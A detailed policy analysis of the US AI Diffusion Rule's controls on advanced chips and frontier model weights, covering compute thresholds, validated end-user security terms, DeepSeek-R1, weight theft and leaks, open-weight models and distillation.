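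Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would reach about 10 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its estimates ranged from about 10 models in a cautious scenario to about 80 in an aggressive one. These figures cover "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many citations, and they include open-weight models, which the rule did not control. They also count each large training run once, even if the developer releases several versions of the model. Each version has its own weights, so the number of separate files needing protection would have been higher.

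It is hard to tell which closed models the moving threshold would still have covered in late 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually disclose how much computing power they use to train their leading models. Outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, for example, has relied partly on benchmark scores to find models that probably passed an earlier mark of 10^25.

A rough calculation is still possible. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs were growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. If Grok-3 only just exceeded 10^26 in February 2025, the same trend would put the largest run at about 1.6 × 10^27 by December 2026. Suppose that the best open model in December 2026 was as good as the best closed model of six or twelve months earlier. The threshold would then depend on how much more efficient published training methods were than those the closed developer had used:

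| Age of the closed model that the best open model matches | Published methods equally efficient | Three times as efficient | Ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.7 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 12 months | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

The estimates in the last column are below 10^26, so the original threshold applies. The highest figure in the table is less than half the size of the largest training run, so the control would still have covered the very largest closed models. Models trained with 2 or 3 × 10^26 operations could have been on either side of the threshold.

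Epoch AI also projected that 11 models in 2030 would have used more than a tenth of the computing power of that year's largest training run, with the number of such models growing 11% a year. This implies about seven such models in 2026, each trained with more than about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If the threshold had stayed at 10^26, the control might have covered most of the roughly 30 models in Epoch AI's projection, minus the open ones. A threshold several times higher would have covered only a handful.

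### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

BIS wanted to control dangerous capabilities, and it used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model, as a "reasonable proxy" for them. It cited research which found that, for a given model design, more training compute generally brings better performance. Epoch AI also considers compute a useful indicator of what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act uses it too, setting a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

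Counting training operations has practical advantages. Developers set a budget of operations before they start training, so they know months in advance whether they will need to protect the weights. They can't know a model's benchmark scores that early, and the model may turn out to have abilities they did not think to test. People working from the same training records should also arrive at similar counts, whereas safety testers might disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A high threshold also exempts small companies, because few organisations have enough chips to reach it.

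The main weakness of a compute threshold is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. BIS's wording allows for this, since the research it cited holds a model's design fixed, and developers keep changing their designs. Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, published that December, says the model uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By BIS's formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth as many, yet V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

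Training compute is also a poor measure of how dangerous a specialised model is. BIS warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts design weapons, but such models usually need far less computing power than a general chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for this. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ECCN 4E091 had no such lower threshold, so it would have covered a harmless video generator trained with 10^26 operations but not a dangerous biology model trained with 10^24.

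How much these errors matter depends on how a government uses the threshold. If exceeding it only prompts a closer look, officials can clear a harmless model after spending some time on it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, exceeding it meant a presumption of denial for most of the world's companies, and the only general exemption was based on the comparison with open models. A developer could not get its model removed from the control by showing that the model had no dangerous abilities. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

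### DeepSeek-R1, the first test

On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek had made R1 by training V3 further, mainly with reinforcement learning. The company later said this extra training took about 147,000 hours of chip time, compared with 2.8 million for V3. If the number of operations rose in proportion to chip time, R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in total, roughly a thirtieth of BIS's threshold.

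The extra 5% made a large difference. In DeepSeek's paper on R1, V3 solved 39% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. R1 solved 80%, about the same as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. Part of the gain came from letting the model write out long chains of reasoning, which uses compute that BIS didn't count. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train much smaller models. One with 7 billion weights solved 55% of the same problems, more than V3, which is almost a hundred times its size.

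R1 showed that a developer could come close to the best available reasoning models with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Mathematics problems don't test whether a model is dangerous, so R1's results on them did not show that a model of its size could help build a weapon. ECCN 4E091 would not have applied to R1 even if DeepSeek had been an Emirati company and had kept the model closed.

R1 also fits part of BIS's argument. BIS had said that foreign developers could already produce models below 10^26 operations and that controlling them would be ineffective, and a Chinese company had now released one for free. Efficient methods also help large developers, since a company that applied DeepSeek's techniques with 10^26 operations could expect a better model than R1. The largest training runs could therefore still produce the most capable models.

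The harder problem for BIS was that, without an amendment to the regulation, its threshold could only rise. R1 did not raise it, because matching R1 took far fewer than 10^26 operations. But R1 suggested that the abilities BIS expected from 10^26 operations might soon be achievable with far fewer. To cover such models, BIS would have had to amend the regulation to lower the threshold, and each reduction would also have covered more ordinary commercial models.

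## How did the rule tie access to chips to the protection of model weights?

Training a model with 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and nearly all such chips fell under US export controls. BIS used its control over these chips to set terms for the models trained on them. It claimed jurisdiction over covered weights that companies produced abroad on controlled chips, and it made the largest chip buyers accept conditions on where they trained covered models, where they stored the weights and how they protected them. If a validated end user broke the terms, BIS could revoke its status, withdraw its chip allocation or refuse it future licences.

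### Jurisdiction over models trained abroad

Ordinary export law applies when an American developer sends weights from California to Singapore, but a model that a Brazilian company trains in São Paulo may never pass through the United States. BIS extended its controls to such models with a foreign direct product rule for weights, section 734.9(l) of the EAR. This provision applied to weights sent to any destination if they met the description in ECCN 4E091 and came from a plant (in practice, a data centre) outside the United States whose equipment was itself subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced chips and computers.

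Suppose the Brazilian company trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips from a factory in Taiwan. Both the chips and the weights are subject to US controls. The company can still use the model on its own servers, since BIS noted that jurisdiction alone did not create a licence requirement. But it needs a US licence to send the weights to a partner in Argentina, or to give them to another Brazilian company within the country, and BIS would presume denial in both cases.

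The control on foreign-made weights also depended on extending the foreign direct product rule for chips to every destination. Before that, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil could fall outside US jurisdiction, in which case any weights trained on it would have too.

The control still applied if a company later fine-tuned the weights or quantized them (stored each weight with fewer digits to make the file smaller), even on chips that were not on the list. However, this rule would not have covered a model trained entirely on unlisted chips outside the United States. Nvidia's H20, for example, fell just below the list's limits, though a developer using it would have needed several times as many chips.

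### Where companies could train covered models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put most of the conditions for validated end users in Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the EAR. Paragraph 7 barred a validated company from training a covered model, "in whole or in part", outside the United States and the listed allies without permission from BIS. The company also could not rent out chips anywhere for training a covered model if the customer was headquartered outside that group. The ban extended to the company's parents and subsidiaries.

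For an American cloud company with validated status, this meant:

| Whose model | Location of the chips | Training a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Norway | Allowed |
| Its own | Malaysia | Needs permission |
| A French customer's | Norway | Allowed |
| A French customer's | Malaysia | Needs permission |
| A Singaporean customer's | Virginia | Needs permission |

The ban did more than the chip quotas to keep validated companies from training frontier models. At 40% of peak speed, the 40,000 H100s that a national validated end user could have in early 2025 would perform 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. The 320,000 it could have in 2027 would take nine days.

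Paragraph 7 made an exception for fine-tuning a covered model, as long as this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. A company could therefore have trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Virginia and fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25 in Malaysia. The 25% limit was roughly five times the share of extra training that DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1, so a developer could have done much of the most valuable late training in a capped country.

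The allowance also had an odd gap for models just below the threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was not yet covered. If its developer added 2 × 10^25 in Malaysia, the model would cross the threshold there, which looks like training a covered model "in part" abroad. Yet the developer could make the same addition to a much larger model without asking permission.

BIS set a similar condition for buyers without validated status in allied countries. To receive chips under the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception, a French cloud company, for example, had to certify that it would not rent them to companies headquartered or located outside the listed allied countries for training covered models.

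The regulation contained no such ban for companies that bought chips under ordinary licences. With 20,000 H100s, a Singaporean company could have trained a covered model in about five months. BIS expected the country allocations to let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier", but in early 2025 a model trained with 10^26 operations was at the frontier. BIS had the power to prevent such training, but it would have had to write a condition into each licence.

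### Where companies could keep the weights

Under paragraph 8, a validated company could store covered weights in the United States and the listed allies. It could also store them at a facility in a capped country if the facility met the security terms in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 and its owner or operator was a company headquartered in the United States or a listed ally. It could not store them in an arms-embargoed country.

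Under these conditions, permission to hold chips did not include permission to hold weights. An Emirati company with national validated status could install hundreds of thousands of H100s in Abu Dhabi, but it could not keep OpenAI's or Google's covered weights in a data centre that it owned and ran itself. An American cloud company could keep its own weights in a data centre next door. As paragraph 8 was worded, the Emirati company's data centre would also have qualified if an American company had operated it.

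Developers without validated status faced nearly the same conditions when they used the licence exception for weights. BIS required any facility in a capped country that received weights under the exception to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, "regardless of whether the facility is designated as a VEU". A developer that kept its weights in the United States and did not seek validated status did not have to meet any security terms, however valuable its model was.

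### The red flag for cloud companies

A loophole remained inside the United States. Suppose a Singaporean company sets up a Delaware subsidiary that rents American chips from a cloud company to train a covered model. When training ends, the cloud company gives the weights to the subsidiary, which isn't an export because they haven't left the country. The subsidiary can then send the weights to Singapore within hours.

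BIS used red flag 28 in its "Know Your Customer" guidance to warn cloud companies about customers who might export a model. The guidance lists signs that a company should investigate before going ahead. The cloud company had to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

This was a weaker control than the training ban. An American cloud company without validated status could still train the model for the Singaporean subsidiary if it asked the question and got a plausible answer. It also had to recognise that the model was covered. A cloud company can estimate the number of operations from how many chips a customer rents and for how long. But it may not know whether the customer is doing part of the training elsewhere, or whether operations used to generate synthetic data should count toward the total.

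### Access to models and rented inference

BIS deliberately left the rest of the world two ways to use advanced AI. Companies could sell access to a covered model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to the model and receive answers. They could also rent out chips for inference, so that customers could run models they chose themselves. Paragraph 7 expressly allowed both, and BIS said it would prohibit them for validated companies only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

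An Indonesian bank could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to run an open model. Under the wording of paragraph 7, a Chinese retailer could do the same. Paragraph 9 made validated companies responsible for keeping their chips away from Chinese military and intelligence bodies, and from uses such as unlawful surveillance, but it did not exclude Chinese commercial customers in general.

National validated end users had to give BIS a list of their customers twice a year, and all validated companies had to log how people used their systems. The terms did not expressly require the companies to find out whose model a customer was running. Someone with a stolen covered model could have tried to run it on chips rented under a false name and through an innocent-looking business.

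The line between inference and training is also less clear than paragraph 7 implies. In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts that a model learns from is inference. A customer could rent thousands of chips to generate those attempts and update the weights on a smaller cluster of its own. A cloud company would have had trouble telling the rented work apart from a chatbot service with many users.

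### The security terms

Supplement No. 10 had 19 paragraphs, covering everything from a company's investors to the disposal of old chips. The main protections were:

| What the company had to do | Paragraph | What this guarded against |
|---|---|---|
| Show that no arms-embargoed country had ownership, control or influence | 13 | A hostile government acting through investors or managers |
| Meet the FedRAMP High standard and pass a yearly outside assessment | 14 | Ordinary hacking, and companies that overrate their own security |
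| Plan for attempts to seize chips | 14 | A local government or armed group taking them |
| Install hardware and software that detects tampering | 14 | Someone secretly altering a machine |
| Have no windows around the servers, and use guards or intrusion alarms | 14 | Break-ins and spying from outside |
| Keep weights on machines that no other organisation uses | 15 | Another cloud customer breaking through to the weights |
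| Limit how fast data can leave | 15 | A hacker or employee copying the weights |
| Track shipments and report thefts within 30 days | 16 | Theft on the way to the data centre |
| Vet staff and watch for insider threats | 18 | An employee working for a foreign state |

FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government approves commercial cloud services for its agencies. Its High level is for unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm. Companies had to put model weights and secret training techniques in the highest category for confidentiality, integrity and availability. They also had to add nine controls from the government's general catalogue of security measures. Each year, an accredited assessor that had already certified a FedRAMP High cloud provider had to confirm compliance.

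Large American cloud companies already ran FedRAMP High services, though they would have had to bring their overseas data centres up to that standard. A Gulf or Indian company might have had to start from scratch. The law firm Wiley expected the largest American cloud companies to be the first to receive universal validated status (*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, 2025).

Paragraph 15 used the size of the weights as a defence. A company had to work out how much data each connection to the weights needed to send, and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, only a narrow, carefully reviewed API could use the connection. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, and a one-gigabit connection is roughly 2,000 times faster. A chatbot that writes 100 tokens a second for each user would reach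 the threshold with roughly 160 users at once, so any busy service would have needed the narrow API.

Such limits give defenders time, because a thief who breaks into the system needs weeks or months to copy the whole file instead of two hours, and has to stay undetected throughout. The limits are less useful against someone who can physically remove a drive, which is one reason for the guards, the alarms with a 15-minute response time and the staff checks.

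Under paragraph 18, companies had to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country. Former employees of private companies from those countries needed extra vetting. The test was employment history, so a Chinese citizen who had only worked in California could pass. The ban on unescorted access also covered former civil servants from Cyprus, which was on the arms-embargo list.

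Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a machine took to respond to a signal from a secure server nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that responds within two milliseconds can't be more than about 200 kilometres from the server.

BIS acknowledged that one firm may own the chips in a data centre while others own the building, run the software or provide the guards. The owner of the chips had to apply for validated status, and if another company operated the chips, that company needed its own validated status.

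No company had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, because Commerce abandoned the rule eight months before they were due to apply. By July 2026 some of their wording was out of date. FedRAMP had renamed its High level "Class D" and its assessors "independent assessors", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

### Could the terms have stopped a state?

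The best-known scale for the security of model weights comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system should be able to withstand:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who put moderate effort into any one target |
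| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state organisations, when the target is a top priority |

The RAND team identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author of the RAND study, explains this work in its own publication, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

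BIS did not say which level its terms matched, but they look closest to level 3. Staff vetting, separate machines and output limits are sensible defences against criminals and dishonest employees. Some of the terms would also have slowed a state attacker, and paragraph 14 borrowed parts of a Defense Department building standard for rooms that hold highly classified information. But FedRAMP High was designed for unclassified data, and companies could keep weights on systems that served customers over the internet. The terms seem unlikely to have stopped a determined Chinese intelligence operation, although China was the country that most concerned BIS.

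American laboratories were probably no better protected at home. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened security for the weights, including limits on outgoing data much like those in paragraph 15. But under its safety policy at the time, these measures were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Laboratories do not publish such ratings, so this was one person's guess.

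If the guess is about right, BIS's terms make more sense than they do when judged against level 5 alone. A thief can choose which copy of a model to steal, so an overseas data centre at level 3 would not have given foreign spies an easier target than a laboratory in California at level 2 or 3. But the terms could not have made the weights much safer overall, because the copy in California would have stayed as exposed as before.

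In 2026, researchers were still working out how to reach level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out the first version of a standard for it that May. The paper describes attackers at this level as having expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". BIS could hardly have required companies to meet a standard that did not yet exist, but it could have kept covered weights out of capped countries until there was one.

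A state might steal the methods for making a model instead of its weights. Paragraph 14 gave secret training techniques the same high rating as weights, but the techniques are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal them and notes that the techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A spy can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and no limit on outgoing data would prevent that.

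## Why did the government control chips and weights together?

A country or group that wants a frontier model can train one, which takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, or obtain weights that someone else has trained. The case for joint controls is that restricting only one route pushes rivals toward the other. The government also wanted the largest data centres and the most advanced training to stay in the United States and allied countries, and some parts of the rule make sense only given that aim.

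### What the government said

In the rule's preamble, BIS based its concerns about weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance on a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security also concluded that AI might make it easier for both states and terrorist groups to develop weapons of mass destruction.

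BIS thought the same models could bring large benefits in areas such as healthcare and education if they were in the hands of "validated entities operating under secure conditions". It therefore offered licences and exceptions instead of banning exports outright. According to its press release, foreign buyers who accepted the security terms would get both the most advanced American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train such models.

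Officials presented chips and weights as parts of one problem. In its guidance, BIS described the risk as "the unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models and largest clusters". Based on its experience with chips, BIS expected Chinese companies to evade controls on weights even more easily through foreign subsidiaries, as Gibson Dunn explains, so it required a licence for every destination.

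### The argument step by step

The full case for joint controls can be set out like this:

1. More capable models will soon let hostile states and groups do serious harm.
2. A rival can get such a model by training it, which takes a very large cluster of advanced chips.
3. A rival can also get one by obtaining finished weights, which avoids the cost of training.
4. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, and American companies hold the weights of most leading models.
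5. If Washington restricts only chips, rivals can go after weights. If it restricts only weights, rivals can buy chips and train their own models.
6. Even a rival with stolen weights needs many chips to run the model at scale, so limits on chips still have some effect after a theft.
7. Washington should therefore control both.

The government warned that some AI models could be dangerous, and it treated large chip clusters and finished weights as two ways to get one. The claim that chip limits still matter after weights are stolen came from commentators, chiefly Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation.

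Shortly before the rule, Heim also argued that leaks from AI companies undermine American export controls. In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim called stealing weights a "shortcut", because whoever gets a copy can "reduce or even bypass" the need for chips.

A simple calculation shows how the two controls could reinforce each other. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Suppose a rival picks the cheaper of training and theft, and then pays to run the model:

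total cost = min(training, theft) + running

The cost of theft includes hackers' wages, bribes and the risk of getting caught. Chip controls make training and running more expensive, and a control on weights, if it works, does the same for theft. Here is an example with invented figures, in millions of dollars:

| Controls | Training | Theft | Running | Rival's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
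| Chips only | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Weights only | 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Both | 2,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 2,100 |

Chip controls alone add only $50 million to the rival's costs, because the rival steals the weights anyway. Weight controls alone add $900 million, and the two together add $1.95 billion, about twice the sum of their separate effects. This assumes that weight controls raise the cost of theft thirtyfold from $100 million. If theft still costs $100 million, joint controls add no more than chip controls alone.

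### Why chips might still matter after a theft

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a commentary RAND published the day after BIS issued the rule, Heim (2025) explains the rule as an attempt to use computing power as a "strategic leverage point". Heim expanded on this in *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a podcast by Frazier, Heim and colleagues. Building a model takes computing power, data and algorithms. Chips are the only physical product among these, so they are the easiest for a government to withhold. Heim added that chips are harder to control than most physical goods because people can use them remotely.

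Companies also need chips to run models after training them. Heim told ChinaTalk that a country short of chips might be able to offer a model to one million users instead of ten million. Its companies would then have less revenue to spend on chips for the next model. A country with ten times as many chips as its competitor could also run ten times as many AI agents, including agents that do AI research.

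Reasoning models strengthened this argument because they use more computing power for each answer. According to Heim, the highest score on ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test, cost over $20,000 in computing power for a single task. A thief would also have to pay for the computing power to run a stolen model. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a state like Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match the original developer's prices.

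Limits on chips do more to stop a thief whose plans need a lot of computing power, such as watching a whole population or running thousands of automated hackers. Getting help with a biological weapon might take only a few long conversations, and about a dozen H100s can hold one copy of a model with a trillion weights. Limits on chips would therefore do little to stop a terrorist group, one of BIS's main worries, once the weights were stolen.

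The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese companies could also transfer a stolen American model's abilities to smaller models, much as DeepSeek did with its own R1. The smaller models would probably lose some of those abilities, but they would need far fewer chips to run.

It was also unclear how short of chips China was. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told ChinaTalk that AI chips reportedly cost less to rent in China than in the United States. He thought this could mean either that China had enough chips or that demand for them was weak.

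The rule made limited use of the argument that someone with stolen weights would still need chips to run them. It let cloud companies outside the arms-embargoed countries rent out chips for inference, apparently even to ordinary Chinese businesses. If BIS was counting on a chip shortage to hold back someone with stolen weights, this was a large gap. Heim described the rule as mostly about where the chips are and who has final authority over them. That authority still has some value, because a cloud company can cut off a suspicious customer, while chips sold to a foreign company are hard to get back.

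### Keeping frontier training at home

Sullivan promised to keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries, partly for security and partly for economic and technological leadership. SecureWorld (2025), a cybersecurity news site, reported that the White House wanted the world's AI to "run on American rails". BIS likewise cited the Export Control Reform Act, which treats American leadership in science and technology as a matter of national security.

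The security case is strongest for data centres that hold frontier weights. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this case, drawing on a memo by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. A host government has physical access to the building and power over the people who work there. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information, and Winter-Levy thinks such an operation would be even easier on Saudi soil. A government might also seize a data centre if it believed a major breakthrough was close, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

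The location of data centres also links the two controls. BIS's quotas for national validated end users were meant to preserve a one-year lead, but a leak of frontier weights from a data centre in a capped country would have erased that lead within hours.

According to Winter-Levy, some supporters of strict controls also feared that having more countries at the frontier would make the AI race more competitive, leaving less time for testing and safeguards. This safety concern goes well beyond the concern about malicious actors in BIS's press release.

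Not all of the location rules follow from the security argument. A universal validated end user could put at most 7% of its computing power in Poland, however well it guarded the data centre. BIS could have defended this limit on security grounds, since anyone who seized a larger data centre would gain more computing power. It is harder to see a security reason for making American cloud companies keep half of their computing power in the United States when BIS trusted Britain and Japan enough to let their companies buy almost unlimited chips. Industrial policy seems a better explanation for this requirement, which Gibson Dunn compared to the government's efforts to bring chip factories to America. The firm found no precedent for such a requirement in the EAR.

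Keeping weights in the United States also protects them from only some kinds of theft, because spies usually steal digital files by hacking, which they can do from anywhere. Heim pointed out in Frazier and colleagues' podcast that an export rule could not set security standards for the American data centres where companies train and run most leading models. Heim wanted the government to require strong protection for weights there too.

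Winter-Levy describes three approaches to AI exports: control, which keeps the best technology within a small group of allies; diffusion, which sells it as widely as possible before competitors can; and leverage, which trades it for concessions. The rule used all three. It restricted frontier technology, allowed fairly free sales of small quantities, and offered larger allocations to governments that signed agreements. Supporters of diffusion thought the controls would backfire. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, called export controls, especially on models, "a losing recipe" for keeping America's lead. If countries facing caps turned to Chinese suppliers, the United States would lose the sales and its influence over how those countries protected their data centres.

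### Thieves do not apply for licences

ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, may seem to have only added paperwork for honest companies. Stealing weights was already a crime, and neither a spy who copies them nor the government that receives them would apply to BIS for a license.

The best explanation is that the control on weights applied to people who held them lawfully. Without it, an American developer could put its best model in a poorly guarded data centre in a capped country, or give a copy to a local partner there, without breaking export law. Under the rule, the developer had to meet the security terms for foreign facilities or get a licence. BIS issued a red flag for cloud companies, which put them at legal risk too. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

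Chip smugglers don't apply for licences either, but export controls give Nvidia and its distributors a reason to check who their customers are. A control on weights could similarly have stopped a front company from getting a model through an ordinary business deal.

This answer doesn't cover hacking within the United States. The rule set no security terms for an ordinary developer's servers in California, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a model from them even if the developer complied with the rule. In the cost calculation above, the control would have raised the cost of getting weights from careless hosts and business partners much more than the cost of hacking the developer.

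Enforcement abroad was another weakness. Gibson Dunn thought BIS had been extending its jurisdiction over foreign-made goods faster than it could enforce it, and doubted whether foreign developers would learn that their models were subject to US law. Janet Egan, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said on the podcast that BIS was reportedly short of money even before the rule greatly enlarged its job.

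Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, questioned whether any organisation could keep all its secrets from China indefinitely, pointing to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American phone networks. Heim was more optimistic, thinking companies could still do a lot to protect weights at low cost. If Schneider is right, controls on weights can only delay a theft, and chips are the more lasting advantage. Three months after DeepSeek released R1, CNAS (2025) similarly called computing power "America's most defensible advantage".

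### Known thefts and leaks

The clearest public cases of leaked weights involve people who had lawful access. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its models in January 2024. Neither model was trained with close to 10^26 operations.

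Spies and hackers have taken other secrets from leading AI companies. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In March 2024, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

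None of these involved a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights, which is what the rule's supporters feared most. But such a theft might never become public, because the developer might not notice it or might prefer not to announce it, and the thief would have good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish stolen weights, because of the diplomatic damage if others learned of the theft.

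Banerjee also argues that unreleased models are the most valuable to steal. If a company uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research, a country that is behind in AI could steal the model and do the same. The rule covered unreleased models that met the training threshold, but developers are likely to keep them on their own servers in the United States, where the rule required the least protection.

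### Open-weight models

Protecting the weights of the best closed model achieves less if anyone can download a model almost as good. DeepSeek made this objection hard to ignore when it published R1 a week after BIS issued the rule. Rhodium Group wrote that US AI policy had swung that week "from extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt".

BIS had anticipated the objection by setting a moving threshold, which would release closed models from the control as open models caught up. Banerjee likewise thinks that if open models are only a few months behind, other countries would have little reason to pay large sums for stolen weights.

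The moving threshold keeps the government from guarding models that no longer need guarding, but it doesn't make those models less dangerous. If a published model can help someone build a biological weapon, the first step of the argument for joint controls is true, and controlling closed weights doesn't prevent that use. Chip controls could still limit how many copies a hostile government can run, but a small group would need only a few chips.

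Sytsma's framework suggests that this problem gets worse with time. Once a developer has shown that a capability is possible, better chips, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce. More actors then find it worth acquiring, so it becomes harder to keep it from all of them. On this view, joint controls can provide time to prepare defences against a dangerous capability, but they can't keep it scarce permanently.

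### Distillation

A rival can also get some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how Chinese companies have used American models in this way. They can have the stronger model write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean up their data, or grade their own model's answers during reinforcement learning. This also saves them chips, because the American company's servers produce the answers.

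Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged over 16 million messages with its model Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that R1 trained on 6.4 billion tokens in the stage where it learned to imitate good answers. If the companies split Lambert's total equally, each would have 8 to 21 times that amount, not the orders of magnitude more that CNAS claims. That is still a lot of data for a stage in which quality matters more than quantity.

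It is hard to tell how much the Chinese models improved as a result. CNAS notes that a proper test would mean training the same model with and without the American answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also argues that competitive companies would not put so much effort into distillation unless it worked. This is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but not that it accounts for most of China's progress.

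The US government has still treated distillation as a security threat. On 23 April 2026, the White House's science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, and outlined steps to help American companies defend themselves. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed a bill to identify, punish and deter such campaigns. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that China's AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes as a sign that they depend on distillation.

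Distillation weakens the case for joint controls because it gives rivals another way to avoid the full cost of training. Suppose in the earlier example a rival could get a good enough model by distillation for $300 million, including the chips to train it. With both controls in place, the rival's total cost would be $400 million instead of $2.1 billion. The distilled model might be worse than the original, and the rival would still need chips to run it. But even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented distillation, because the rule deliberately allowed developers to sell access to their models around the world.

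BIS's provision on synthetic data did apply to some distillation. A foreign company that distilled a covered American model could have needed a US licence to export the resulting model if it had trained that model on controlled chips. But the campaign against Claude would probably have supplied less than the 10% of training at which the provision applied. Even 400 billion tokens, used once each, are less than 3% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. A company could also have avoided the control by publishing its new model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1.

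## How much could a thief have done with stolen weights and the chips the rule allowed?

Someone who steals a finished model doesn't have to train it, so the AI Diffusion Rule's chip limits could only restrict a thief's ability to run the model or train it further. The rough calculations below again assume that an H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed. They show that the limits restricted training much more than running.

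### Training from scratch

A country's allocation of roughly 50,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in 58 days. The 1,700 H100s that a small buyer could import in a year without a licence would take 4.7 years. A buyer who added another 1,700 every January would finish in about two years and seven months. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.6-fold a year, they would by then be about 50 times as big as when the buyer started.

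The 40% assumption is slightly generous. By DeepSeek's figures for V3, its H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, achieved about 33% of the H100's 16-bit peak. These figures also exclude the chips developers need for experiments and failed runs.

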